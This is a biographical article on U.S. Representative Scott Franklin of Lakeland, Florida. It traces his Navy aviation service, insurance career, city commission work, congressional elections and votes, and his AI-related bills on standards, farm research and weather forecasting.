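# Scott Franklin: from Navy aviator and Lakeland businessman to Florida congressman

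## Navy aviator, insurance executive and city commissioner, to 2020

Clifford Scott Franklin is a Republican member of the U.S. House of Representatives from Lakeland, a city in central Florida between Tampa and Orlando. As of December 2026, he is in his third term and represents Florida's 18th Congressional District. According to the Office of Congressman Scott Franklin, he sits on the Appropriations Committee, which decides how much federal agencies may spend each year and on what conditions, and chairs the Environment Subcommittee of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. His work in Congress now includes artificial intelligence. Before entering Congress, he had careers in naval aviation and insurance and served three years on Lakeland's city commission.

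### The Navy

Scott Franklin was born in Thomaston, Georgia, on August 23, 1964, and graduated from Lakeland High School in 1982. The fullest account of his early career is a November 2022 interview with the local news site LkldNow, *Scott Franklin reflects on his military service and Jan. 6*. He traced his wish to fly to a Houston parade for the Apollo 11 astronauts, days before his fifth birthday, where he saw the Navy's display team pass overhead in F-4 Phantoms. As a high school senior he applied to all the military academies, and all of them accepted him. He chose the Naval Academy because he wanted to fly jets off aircraft carriers and, he said, anybody can take off from land. He graduated in 1986, then attended flight school in Pensacola. Legilist's directory entry, *Scott Franklin*, also lists a master's degree in business administration from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University,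 which he received in 1994 while on active duty.

Franklin flew the S-3 Viking, a twin-engine jet that the Navy brought into service in 1974 to hunt Soviet submarines from carriers. Its crew of a pilot and three sensor operators searched with radar, floating sonar buoys, and a detector for the small disturbance that a submarine's hull makes in the earth's magnetic field. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *S-3B Viking "Navy One"* explains that after the Cold War the upgraded S-3B moved toward surveillance and precision strikes, and also became the carrier's main tanker, refueling other aircraft in flight. A U.S. Navy fact file lists an imaging radar and an infrared sensor among its equipment, both useful for finding things on land at night. Franklin's decorations, many of which LkldNow listed, roughly reflect this change. In 1991 he received an award for anti-submarine warfare, and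 by 1998 the Navy was commending him for refueling planes on their way out of Iraq.

Although Iraqis shot at his aircraft on other missions, Franklin told LkldNow that his worst moment on a combat flight was nearly hitting a mountain in northern Iraq in 1991. The United States and its allies had begun Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurds who fled after Saddam Hussein's forces put down their rebellion following the Gulf War. Franklin, then a lieutenant, was looking for Iraqi tanks that attacked Kurdish villages at night and hid again before sunrise. He was flying very low up a valley in the dark, with a paper map, while his navigator concentrated on the tanks. When he noticed that he could no longer see stars through the windscreen, he pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft, which was in the wrong valley, missed a mountainside by about 200 feet.

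LkldNow dates the flight to the spring of 1991 and says Franklin reached the carrier USS Forrestal in March, but other evidence points to the summer. In *Wing's postwar mission was saving lives*, an article for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, Miller (1991) reported that the Forrestal received its orders on May 30 and that its aircraft flew 911 sorties in support of the operation between June 14 and September 16. Seaforces Online's *CVW-6*, a chronology of the ship's air wing, also starts the deployment on May 30. Miller's article supports Franklin's account that the S-3Bs flew reconnaissance and that the wing's planes reached Iraq by flying east through Turkey and along the Syrian border. The rest of the setting is therefore probably right even though the month is probably wrong, but the story of the near miss itself depends on Franklin's own memory 31 years later.

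According to his official biography, he flew from 13 carriers and took part in combat operations in the Gulf, Bosnia and Kosovo. He received medals for Bosnia and the former Yugoslavia in 1995 and 1996. In December 1998 he took part in Operation Desert Fox, a short campaign of air and missile strikes on Iraq. A second NATO medal covers operations aboard USS Enterprise from January through March 1999, which probably refers to Kosovo. Many of his decorations were for less visible work, such as an airframe safety change across the S-3 fleet and proposals about malfunctioning wing flaps. In 1998 Sea Control Wing Atlantic, the parent command of the East Coast Viking squadrons, named him its senior pilot of the year.

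Franklin left active duty in mid-1999, according to LkldNow, or in 2000, according to Legilist, and spent the next 12 years in the reserve. One weekend a month he worked in the Navy section of U.S. Central Command, the headquarters in Tampa that directs American operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. He had asked to join its crisis response team, so when he saw the first footage from New York on September 11, 2001, he expected a phone call, which came about 20 minutes later. Within days of leaving home he was at an air operations center in Bahrain, where he stayed for six weeks and helped plan the first strikes on Afghanistan. He recalled that the military had contingency plans for almost everywhere else but had to write the one for Afghanistan from scratch.

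Franklin was recalled a second time around Christmas and spent 13 months split between Central Command and the Gulf region. Part of his job was to brief representatives of the 40 or 50 countries with offices at the headquarters. He had to limit classified material to what each country was allowed to hear, knowing that some of the representatives were also there to collect information on one another. Later, while the Army's planners were busy with Iraq, his superiors assigned him and two other Navy commanders to start the Afghan National Army. None of the three knew anything about armies, so they began by reading Army manuals to learn the vocabulary. Franklin compared them to the Three Stooges, and he has partly blamed that beginning for the Afghan force's later failures.

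Franklin told LkldNow that Congress gave him back a connection to a larger purpose that he had felt on active duty in the Navy and then missed. His campaign's *Meet Scott Franklin* attributes his "mission-focused, results-driven approach" more broadly to a lifetime of service.

### Lanier Upshaw

Franklin went from active duty to Lanier Upshaw, a Lakeland insurance agency whose chief executive was his father, Jim Franklin. Its namesake founded the firm in 1941. An independent agency like this one places its clients' policies with insurance companies, which carry the risk, and advises the clients on limiting their losses. When BRP Group (2019) announced that it would buy the business, the agency had about 60 employees in Lakeland and Tampa and annual revenue of about $8 million. It specialized in healthcare, higher education, construction, property and non-profit organizations. Franklin's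 *Financial Disclosure Report* (2020), which he filed as a candidate for Congress, lists 24 clients under the heading of risk management, including several builders, a bank, a law firm, a turbine company and a theater company.

Accounts differ on how long Franklin ran the agency. According to his official biography, he led it "as President & CEO for 20 years" before 2020. LkldNow reported that he became president in 2003, after returning from Central Command, and succeeded his father as chief executive two years later. Twenty years is roughly his entire time at the firm, including the 13 months he was away on military service. LkldNow's dates are more specific and more believable, and they give him about 15 years as chief executive.

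Baldwin Krystyn Sherman Partners (BKS Partners), a subsidiary of the publicly traded BRP Group of Tampa, bought substantially all of Lanier Upshaw's assets in January 2020. The official biography calls this a merger and dates it to January 1, but legally it was a sale. BRP Group's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the securities regulator, records that the deal closed on January 2 with effect from the day before. It gives a combined figure of about $41.6 million for Lanier Upshaw and a second company, Highland Risk Services, without breaking it down. The sellers took some of the price in BRP shares. According to Franklin's own disclosure, he received 312,231 shares, worth about $4.9 million at the agreed price. He and three other former shareholders could also receive further payments after one year and after three. Franklin stayed on with the buyer as a managing partner.

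### The Lakeland City Commission

Franklin was still running the agency when he entered politics. He told LkldNow that in 2017 he got tired of hearing Republican friends complain without doing anything, and decided it was time to "put up or shut up." He ran for the Southeast District seat on the Lakeland City Commission, a non-partisan office. His opponent, Sandy Toledo, a former teacher well known for her volunteer work, did not seek money from big donors. Franklin raised $54,525 with the support of Lakeland First, a political action committee founded by business people, LkldNow reported on election night (*City Commission gets new majority, strong mayor fails*). He won by 8,394 votes to 4,604, or 64.6 percent to 35.4 percent. Citywide turnout was 30.85 percent in the final count (*2017 Lakeland Municipal Election*, 2017).

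The commission he joined in January 2018 has seven members, including the mayor, who chairs its meetings and represents the city at ceremonies. The commissioners set policy and decide how the city spends its money, and an appointed city manager runs the administration. On the day of Franklin's election, 69 percent of voters rejected a plan to give the manager's executive power to the mayor. At a November 2018 workshop, LkldNow reported, the commissioners divided up $1.7 million in fines from red-light cameras. They set aside $1 million as a guarantee for any major airline that would start daily flights from the city's airport, $190,000 for a homelessness program and $50,000 for public education about a possible city broadband project.

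As a candidate, Franklin had said his top priority was a "more user-friendly relationship" between city hall and residents. Eight months after his election, he told The Lakelander, a local magazine, that the commission would move its meetings from Monday mornings to later in the day so that people with jobs could attend. He thought the change was worth the overtime and extra staff it required. In the same interview, he credited the Navy with helping him in the work by making him more tolerant of other people's opinions and better at working in a team.

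The commission argued at length over a Confederate monument in Munn Park, in the middle of downtown. Franklin had no part in the decision to move it, which the previous commission made by a 4-3 vote on December 4, 2017, as LkldNow (2017) reported. The new commission had to decide where it should go and who should pay. Franklin argued for Veterans Memorial Park over Roselawn Cemetery, where a number of Confederate soldiers are buried. He said that the federal government recognizes those soldiers as veterans and that the city should honor them as it honors the dead of other wars. On May 7, 2018, the commission voted 7-0 for the park, with private donations to cover the cost, and LkldNow's later account credits Franklin with swaying his colleagues on the location. Moorehead, a Black neighborhood, had once stood on the site of the park. Critics included Ken Glover, a past president of the NAACP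 who had wanted the monument moved to the cemetery. He called the decision "pouring salt on an open wound" in FOX 13's *Lakeland will move Confederate monument to Veterans Memorial Park*.

Donations then stalled at about $26,000, against an estimated cost of $225,000. At the November 2018 workshop the commission voted 4-3 to use up to $225,000 of the camera fines instead. Franklin voted no, but he had just supported a failed motion to spend $125,000 of the same money and rely on matching donations for the rest. Two weeks later he told colleagues that many constituents felt the commission had breached their trust by reversing the May decision, and LkldNow reported that he asked whether a reversal needed five votes. The city charter did require five. On November 19, after 35 people had spoken, nearly all of them for public funding, the measure passed 5-2, with Franklin and Commissioner Bill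 Read opposed. In LkldNow's *Reaffirmed red light camera funds will move the monument* (2018) he defended the May compromise as a win for both sides and described public funding as a win-lose solution. But he had supported spending $125,000 in public money, so his objection seems to have been mostly to the size of the public share and to the way the commission went back on its word.

In 2020 Franklin also served as mayor pro tem. The commission appoints one of its members to this post to preside over meetings when the mayor is absent, according to LkldNow's *LaLonde joins City Commission, Madden becomes mayor pro tem*. In June, when the commissioners first decided against a mask mandate, Franklin said he would rather educate people and pass a resolution encouraging masks. He argued that a mandate would put business owners in a bad position and said he was "not in favor of putting something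 forward that we cannot enforce," according to FOX 13's *Despite community spread, Lakeland commissioners decide against mandating face coverings*.

The majority changed its mind within weeks. On July 2 the commission voted 5-2 to require masks in indoor spaces where people could not keep six feet apart. Franklin and Read again dissented, according to the City of Lakeland's *Lakeland City Commission Passes Resolution Requiring Masks Within Corporate Limits* (2020). The split was the same in August, even though the county's chief health officer had told commissioners that the mandate had helped to slow the virus in its first month, as LkldNow's *Lakeland extends mask mandate to Sept. 8* reported. By September a third commissioner, Chad McLeod, had joined the two, and the mandate survived 4-3, according to The Southern (2020), a student newspaper. Franklin was by then running for Congress,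 which required him to give up his seat. His resignation took effect on January 3, 2021, almost a year before his term would have ended.

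## Election to Congress and committee work, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, two months after the sale of his insurance agency, Franklin announced that he would run for Congress against Ross Spano, a fellow Republican in his first term. Spano represented Florida's 15th Congressional District, which then included all of Lakeland. Sitting members of Congress seldom lose primaries, but a legal problem had made Spano vulnerable.

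### The 2020 election

For his first campaign, in 2018, Spano borrowed about $180,000 from two friends and lent most of it to the campaign. Candidates may lend their campaigns unlimited amounts of their own money. But federal law generally treats money that a friend lends a candidate for a campaign as a contribution from the friend, and in 2018 an individual could give a candidate only $2,700 per election. Spano acknowledged that the loans might have broken the law but said he had believed they were proper. By the time Franklin entered the race, federal investigators were looking into the loans. Senior Republicans took sides in the contest, according to Florida Daily's *Scott Franklin Ousts Ross Spano in GOP Primary*.

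Franklin won the August 18 primary by 1,471 votes, with 30,736 (51.2 percent) to his opponent's 29,265 (48.8 percent). Florida Daily reported a margin of fewer than 600 votes, but the percentages in the same report differ by 2.6 points, which is more than 1,500 of the roughly 60,000 votes cast.

Franklin won the general election more easily, beating the Democrat, Alan Cohn, by 216,374 votes to 174,297, or 55.4 percent to 44.6 percent. His share was close to Donald Trump's 56.6 percent in Polk County, which includes Lakeland, as Friedman reported in *Franklin wins House race as Republicans sweep Polk*. The 15th District covered only part of the county. Eastern Polk was in the district of Darren Soto, the only Democrat on Polk ballots to win that year.

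### Votes on the 2020 election, veterans and spending

Franklin took office on January 3, 2021. Three days later, Congress met to count the electoral votes for president, and a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and interrupted the count. When the House resumed that night, Franklin was one of 139 Republicans who voted to reject electoral votes that Joe Biden had won, but the objections failed. The objectors argued mainly that officials and courts in some states had changed voting rules without the consent of their legislatures. Critics answered that the states had certified their results, that courts had heard and dismissed dozens of challenges, and that Congress should not override the voters.

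In 2022 Franklin voted against the Honoring our PACT Act, which expanded health care and disability benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, including smoke from open pits where the military burned waste. The law presumes that military service caused certain listed illnesses, so veterans who served in covered places and periods no longer have to prove the connection. Republican opponents objected to the cost, roughly $280 billion over ten years, and warned that new claims would overwhelm the already slow Department of Veterans Affairs. Supporters regarded the benefits as part of the cost of the wars. Franklin's vote stands out because he is a retired Navy commander who served in the Gulf region, and because he joined the House Veterans' Affairs Committee the following year.

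Franklin has voted with his party on large spending bills. He voted against the $1.2 trillion infrastructure law of November 2021, which only 13 House Republicans supported. In July 2025 he voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law central to President Trump's second-term program, which only two House Republicans opposed. Its supporters mainly wanted to keep the 2017 tax cuts from expiring, and they defended its new Medicaid rules as a way to limit the program to people who should be on it. Critics cited Congressional Budget Office estimates that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over a decade and leave about 10 million more people without health insurance. The estimated deficit increase is many times the projected cost of the PACT Act, so concern about deficits cannot by itself explain his votes on both bills.

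He also voted for the October 2023 resolution in which the House declared its solidarity with Israel after the Hamas attack. The resolution provided no money.

### Committees, and the difference between authorizing and funding

Franklin's committee assignments have changed with each Congress, the two-year period between House elections:

| Congress | Franklin's committees |
|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2023) | Armed Services; Oversight and Reform |
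| 118th (2023–2025) | Appropriations; Science, Space, and Technology; Veterans' Affairs |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Appropriations; Science, Space, and Technology, where he chairs the Environment Subcommittee |

In 2024 he also served on the House AI Task Force, a temporary group that could recommend laws but not write them.

The important change came in 2023, when Franklin gained seats on both the Science Committee and the Appropriations Committee. The Science Committee is an authorizing committee, which writes the laws that create programs and govern what they may do. Such a law often names a sum that Congress may spend on the program each year, but the sum is usually only a target or a ceiling. The agency gets its money when Congress passes a separate appropriations act, which starts in the Appropriations Committee.

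The Science Committee might write a law telling the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, to start a forecasting program at up to $100 million a year. The appropriators could then provide all of that money, some of it, or none. Similarly, a law defining the duties of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, would not by itself pay for its staff.

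Hurricane Ian badly damaged Florida's citrus groves in September 2022, and that December Congress appropriated aid for the year's crop losses. Florida's growers wanted the Department of Agriculture to send their share to the state as a block grant, a lump sum that the state would then distribute, but the department lacked the legal authority to do so. Early in 2023 Franklin introduced the Block Grant Assistance Act, which would have amended the December law to allow this.

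The Environment Subcommittee, which he has chaired since 2025, covers weather and ocean research and the science behind environmental policy. As chair, he can call hearings, choose most of the witnesses, and push agencies for answers, but he cannot set their budgets. His second committee seat gives him a say in those budgets, though he is one of about 60 members there, and the full House and the Senate must also agree.

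### From the 15th District to the 18th

After the 2020 census, Florida redrew its congressional map, and Franklin's seat became the 18th District. The previous 18th had been on the Atlantic coast, but the new one was essentially the successor to his old 15th. It took in most of Polk County, six inland counties to the south and east (DeSoto, Glades, Hardee, Hendry, Highlands and Okeechobee), and part of Collier County around the farming town of Immokalee. In Lakeland the boundary ran along Florida Avenue, and Franklin kept the eastern part of the city. The western half went to a new 15th District, where Cohn ran again in 2022 and lost to the Republican Laurel Lee, according to LkldNow's *Election results Lisa Miller leads for re-election to school board*.

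The new seat was safer for a Republican. Ballotpedia's *Florida's 18th Congressional District election, 2024* cites an estimate that Trump would have beaten Biden within its lines in 2020 by 60.9 percent to 38.1 percent. Franklin's only real competition in 2022 came from within his party. LkldNow described him as a conservative who reliably voted the party line, and reported that all four of his primary opponents ran to his right. Franklin won the primary with about 73 percent, and Jennifer Raybon finished second with 10.7 percent. No Democrat filed for the general election, which Franklin won with 74.7 percent against Keith Hayden Jr., who had no party affiliation, and a write-in candidate who received 158 votes.

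The 2024 election is a better measure of his support because he had a Democratic opponent. He defeated Andrea Doria Kale by 225,170 votes to 119,637, or 65.3 percent to 34.7 percent. Trump carried the district by 64 percent to 35 percent on the same day, so Franklin did about as well as any Republican could have expected there. WUSF's *Lee and other Polk Republican incumbents sweep congressional races* (2024) reported that Lee had the narrowest of the region's Republican victories, winning by 8 points.

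### The 2026 map and a close reelection

Florida redrew its congressional districts again in 2026. On April 29, the legislature passed a map proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis, who signed it on May 4. Republicans held 20 of the state's 28 House seats, and the map was meant to give them about 24. Opponents sued under the Fair Districts Amendment, a provision of the state constitution that forbids drawing districts to favor a party. On May 26, a judge left the map in place for the November election.

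Franklin's district was one of the districts that became less Republican, because a party has to spread its supporters more thinly to win more seats with the same voters. The district now centers on Polk County. In August, Legis1, a political news and data service, described it as covering much of central and northern Polk and a small piece of neighboring Osceola County. Legis1 also cited an estimate by the election analysts at Inside Elections that a typical Republican would win there by 58.1 percent to 41.1 percent.

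Few people expected a close race. Franklin had no primary opponent. The Democratic nominee, Curtis Gibson, was a former city commissioner from Lake Wales, a small city in Polk County, and Deva Simmons, a developmental therapist, ran without a party. By mid-October Franklin's campaign had spent $625,069 and Gibson's $10,756. Cook Political Report's *Florida FL-18 House 2026* said that since defeating Spano, Franklin "has had no trouble winning reelection." It rated the seat Solid Republican but had last updated that rating in February 2025, more than a year before the new map. Two other forecasters were slightly more cautious, rating it Likely Republican.

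On November 3, Franklin won by fewer than 10,000 votes:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Franklin (Republican) | 137,715 | 50.33% |
| Curtis Gibson (Democrat) | 127,776 | 46.70% |
| Deva Simmons (no party affiliation) | 8,132 | 2.97% |

His lead had shrunk from 30.6 points in 2024 to 3.6, but the district had changed. A fairer benchmark is the 17-point Republican advantage that Inside Elections had estimated for the new district, which he missed by about 13 points. Across Florida, the Republican lead in the combined House vote shrank by nearly 14 points between 2024 and 2026. Franklin's result therefore seems to reflect a bad year for his party more than voters' opinion of him, although an incumbent with so much more money might have hoped to do better than his party did statewide. Republicans again won 20 seats and Democrats 8, so the new map did not produce the intended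 gains.

Franklin's fourth term begins in January 2027, when the new boundaries also take effect. His chairmanship does not carry over automatically. The majority party in the House holds every committee and subcommittee chair and most of the seats on Appropriations. Franklin could be reappointed to lead the Environment Subcommittee if Republicans hold the majority, but if Democrats do, he could be at most its ranking member. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority, who can question witnesses and propose amendments but does not control the agenda.

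## First work on artificial intelligence, 2023 and 2024

Franklin first worked on artificial intelligence in Congress in August 2021, seven months into his first term, through a bill about competition with China. By the time he joined the Science Committee in 2023, the subject was getting much more attention in Congress. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Kevin McCarthy, Speaker of the House until October 2023, arranged briefings for members with AI industry leaders.

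Farming gave Franklin a local reason to follow AI. Florida's fruit and vegetable growers need many workers at harvest and have had trouble finding them. Much of the picking is hard to mechanize because a machine has to find the fruit among the leaves and remove it without bruising it. AI that recognizes objects in images could help find the fruit. Growers also lose crops to freezes and hurricanes, and better forecasts would give them more time to prepare. Franklin belongs to both the AI and the agriculture research caucuses, informal groups of members with a shared interest, according to his office's *Committee Assignments*.

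### The 2021 bill on global standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a file format or a method for testing a product. Engineers from interested companies write many standards in committees that meet for years, and companies usually adopt them voluntarily. A company whose methods end up in a standard has an advantage because its competitors have to adapt. Small companies often cannot spare the money or staff to take part.

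Franklin's first AI bill, H.R. 4956, would have paid some of those costs. He introduced it on August 6, 2021, with three original cosponsors: Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrats Jerry McNerney of California and Jason Crow of Colorado. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Leadership in Global Tech Standards Act of 2021* (2021) would have had the Small Business Administration award competitive grants to small American companies so that their employees could attend standards meetings, propose new work and volunteer for leadership roles. Applicants would have needed deep expertise in emerging technologies, including AI, and had to commit knowledgeable staff for the whole grant period. They would also have had to help coordinate with the government on national security, although the government could not dictate the standards.

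The bill authorized $1 million a year, a small sum for competing with China. That would have covered, for example, 40 companies at $25,000 each. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would have handled part of the administration. NIST and the Small Business Administration would have set up a panel of government and outside experts to rank the standards that applicants proposed.

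Franklin and Obernolte explained their reasons in *The United States must lead the way on artificial intelligence standards*, an opinion article for The Hill. They argued that the first to enter a new industry sets its standards, as American companies did with personal computers, and that China's government intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. They credited the idea for the grants to the National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended them to Congress earlier in 2021. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had already offered a similar bill, and the two congressmen said theirs added safeguards on how companies would spend the money.

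The article is more persuasive about China's ambitions than about its success. Its evidence that China was already ahead in setting standards came from parts of telecommunications, while for AI it quoted a 2017 Chinese government plan. Still, paying for small companies to attend meetings is a modest response that makes sense even if China had less influence than the article suggested.

Two more Democrats, Jared Golden and Josh Gottheimer, later signed on, but the bill died in the Small Business Committee, according to LegiScan's *Leadership in Global Tech Standards Act of 2021* (2021). Franklin returned to the subject three years later as an original cosponsor of Obernolte's Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act, H.R. 10281, with the Democrats Doris Matsui and Ted Lieu. Obernolte introduced it on December 4, 2024, according to AIP's *Promoting United States Leadership in Standards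 Act* (2024). Under the new bill, NIST and the State Department would have taken the lead in encouraging and enabling Americans to take part in standards work. The App Association, a trade group for software companies, welcomed it as the companion to a bill that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved in July. It lapsed when that Congress ended a month after its introduction.

The effort has since continued in a bill that Franklin did not introduce. Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, and Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2026), H.R. 9326, in June 2026 with the same statement of purpose. The Science Committee, on which Franklin sits, approved it on July 21, according to AIP's *Utilize Standards for All (USA) Act of 2026* (2026).

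### Research grants for AI on farms

Franklin's second AI bill, the Land Grant Research Prioritization Act (H.R. 4162), came directly from his district's concerns. He introduced it on June 15, 2023. It would have amended a 1990 farm law that lists high-priority subjects for which the Department of Agriculture may award research and extension grants. Extension means bringing research results to farmers, largely through the land-grant universities, which Congress originally endowed with federal land to teach agriculture and engineering.

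The U.S. House of Representatives' *Land Grant Research Prioritization Act of 2023* (2023) added four subjects to the list:

| New subject | What the grants could support |
|---|---|
| Mechanization | Machines for farm work, with a possible emphasis on harvesting specialty crops |
| Artificial intelligence | Developing and evaluating farm uses of AI, with a possible emphasis on specialty crops |
| Invasive species | Land-grant university research on controlling invasive plants and animals |
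| Aquaculture | Land-grant university research on raising fish and other aquatic species |

Specialty crops are mainly fruits, vegetables, nuts and nursery plants. They include the citrus that Franklin's constituents grow, and they depend more on hand labor than corn or wheat does. A researcher who wanted to train a machine to pick oranges could have applied under either of the first two headings.

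The bill would have allowed, but not required, the department to make grants for these purposes and to favor specialty crops. It provided no new money, so AI projects would have competed with the subjects already on the list. These limits made the bill cheap and uncontroversial. Franklin has some influence over the money because he is now vice chairman of the Appropriations subcommittee that funds the Department of Agriculture.

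The five original cosponsors were all from Florida: the Republicans Maria Salazar, Neal Dunn, Daniel Webster and Laurel Lee, and the Democrat Darren Soto, whose district then bordered Franklin's. LegiScan's *Land Grant Research Prioritization Act of 2023* (2023) lists three later additions, including Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat. The bill went to an Agriculture subcommittee on August 21, 2023, and got no further. Marco Rubio, then a Florida senator, had introduced a companion bill in July with two Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, according to ProPublica's *Land Grant Research Prioritization Act of 2023* (2023). That bill also stalled in committee.

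Proposals this narrow usually become law, if at all, as part of a farm bill, the large package through which Congress periodically renews agricultural programs. Some of the language reached a Senate farm bill, which did not pass. ETO AGORA's *Rural Prosperity and Food Security Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces a section of that bill with matching wording on invasive species and harvesting machines. The drafters could have taken the wording from either Franklin's bill or Rubio's companion bill.

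Franklin and Bishop reintroduced their proposal on February 26, 2026, as H.R. 7734. *Bishop, Franklin Introduce Bill to Strengthen Agricultural Research & Innovation* (Office of Sanford Bishop, 2026) described the bill as giving land-grant universities dedicated access to existing grants for AI and mechanization research. The 2023 text had reserved only the invasive species and aquaculture grants for those universities. In *Franklin, Bishop Act to Strengthen Agricultural AI Research & Innovation* (Office of Scott Franklin), Franklin listed the growers' difficulties as "labor shortages, inflation, supply chain disruption, invasive diseases and extreme weather." All four senators from Florida and Georgia, two from each party, introduced a companion bill, according to *Sens. Ossoff, Moody, Rev. Warnock, Scott Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

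### The House AI Task Force

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the House AI Task Force. Each appointed 12 members, so neither party had a majority. The chair was Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. The co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who called himself "a recovering Computer Science major" in the announcement.

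Franklin was one of the 12 Republicans Johnson chose. Obernolte had already cosponsored his standards bill, and Dunn and Lee had cosponsored his agriculture bill. Florida was unusually well represented, with four of the 12 Republicans (Franklin, Dunn, Lee and Kat Cammack) on the list published by the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024).

The leaders asked for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, which the members would develop in consultation with the committees responsible for each subject. This was partly why the leaders chose members from those committees. Both leaders wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but Johnson wanted to consider carefully which guardrails on the technology "may be needed," while Jeffries said that certain guardrails "must be put in place."

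### The FedScoop interview

Franklin discussed his views on bias, elections and cybersecurity, three of the most common worries about AI at the time, in a 2024 interview with FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the federal government. A system that learns from past lending or hiring decisions can repeat the unfairness in them. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Tools that help defenders find flaws in software can also help attackers find them first. Neither of Franklin's two bills dealt with any of these problems.

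Franklin had not decided which guardrails he wanted. That was a reasonable position for someone the Speaker had appointed to study the question, and it was closer to Johnson's language than to Jeffries'. The interview is therefore not evidence that he supported any particular rule, such as mandatory safety tests or legal liability for developers.

Franklin was clearer about his fear that the states would create a patchwork of rules. A company that offers the same AI product nationwide might have to meet dozens of separate requirements, and a small company would find that harder than Google would. The concern was becoming practical. In May 2024 Colorado enacted a broad law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and in September California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest models. Defenders of state laws reply that states act because Congress has not, and that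 blocking their laws without passing a federal one would leave people with less protection. Franklin also had not said how strict a single national rule should be.

His 2021 bill is a useful guide to how he sees industry's role. It would have paid company experts to help write standards and prevented the government from dictating the result. Companies know their own systems best, which is a good reason to involve them. But they also benefit from weak standards, and the bill did little to bring in people whom AI might harm. Its expert panel had places for universities and non-profit institutions but none specifically for consumers or workers.

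The interview also covered jobs, a more complicated subject for Franklin than for many members. Most public debate is about AI replacing people who want to keep their work, but some growers cannot find enough fruit pickers, and his agriculture bill would have supported machines to do the picking. People who pick fruit for a living could still lose from it, since the machines could also replace workers when there is no shortage.

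His most specific prediction was about war. Franklin, who had flown combat missions, said that machines would not decide to kill without a human for at least a generation, which would mean until the 2040s. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The agreement suggests that many governments expect to need such rules well before the 2040s, though it does not prove him wrong.

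### The task force's report

The task force published its final report on December 17, 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The members generally preferred to proceed in steps and to let existing agencies regulate AI in the industries they already oversaw. Lieu called the report "only the first step" in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024).

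The members found that AI could make farming more productive but that poor rural internet connections were limiting its use. Equipment that sends images or sensor readings to a remote computer is of little use in a field with no signal. The members also wanted the Department of Agriculture to use AI better in running its own programs. Franklin's bill addressed a different obstacle, the shortage of research on crops like citrus.

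The task force favored keeping the American approach, in which industry leads the writing of voluntary standards and NIST provides technical help. Franklin had been arguing for much the same thing since 2021, as had Obernolte, who led the task force. Lieu had joined both of them on the new standards bill 13 days before the report came out. The report does not credit its recommendations to individual members. Franklin's earlier bills show that he agreed with parts of it, but not that he wrote those parts or persuaded others to accept them.

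The task force members were most cautious about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. They said Congress could preempt state AI laws broadly or only on certain points, set a federal minimum that states could exceed, or set a maximum that they could not. They saw benefits and drawbacks in preemption and recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in different industries. Franklin's worry about a patchwork of state laws was therefore firmer than the task force's collective recommendation.

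## From task force recommendations to a frontier AI bill, 2025 and 2026

After the House AI Task Force published its report in December 2024, Franklin, who had already written a narrow AI bill about a practical problem in Florida, took the lead in the House on another. By the summer of 2026 he had also signed on to a much broader bill, written and led by others, that would regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models.

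### Weather forecasting and research computing

Franklin introduced the TAME Extreme Weather and Wildfires Act in the House in April 2025, a few months after he became chair of the Environment Subcommittee. The bill would direct the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to use AI to improve forecasts of severe weather and wildfires. Senators Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, introduced a Senate version.

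A conventional forecast starts from measurements of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the equations of physics to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, repeating the calculation until the forecast extends to next week. Developers train an AI model on decades of weather records to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, without most of those equations. The model can produce a ten-day global forecast in about a minute on one machine, so forecasters can run it many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many of the runs bring a hurricane to Tampa Bay.

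The agency would turn its records into datasets that developers can use to train AI models, and would also develop and test its own. Testing matters because these models learn from past examples, which include few of the worst storms.

Franklin has also supported the CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte, the task force's chair, introduced in March 2025 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The National Science Foundation began offering this shared pool of computing power, data and software as a pilot in 2024. Most universities cannot afford to train a large model, so academics who want to study one often depend on the company that built it.

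### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

On May 22, 2025, Franklin voted for the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing their own laws on AI models or automated decisions, with some exceptions. LawAI, a legal research group, later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing."

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so it would have failed if Franklin or any other supporter had switched sides. The moratorium was a small part of a very large bill, so his vote shows he was willing to accept it but doesn't show whether he would have supported it on its own. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and Franklin voted for the final version without it two days later.

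### The Great American AI Act draft

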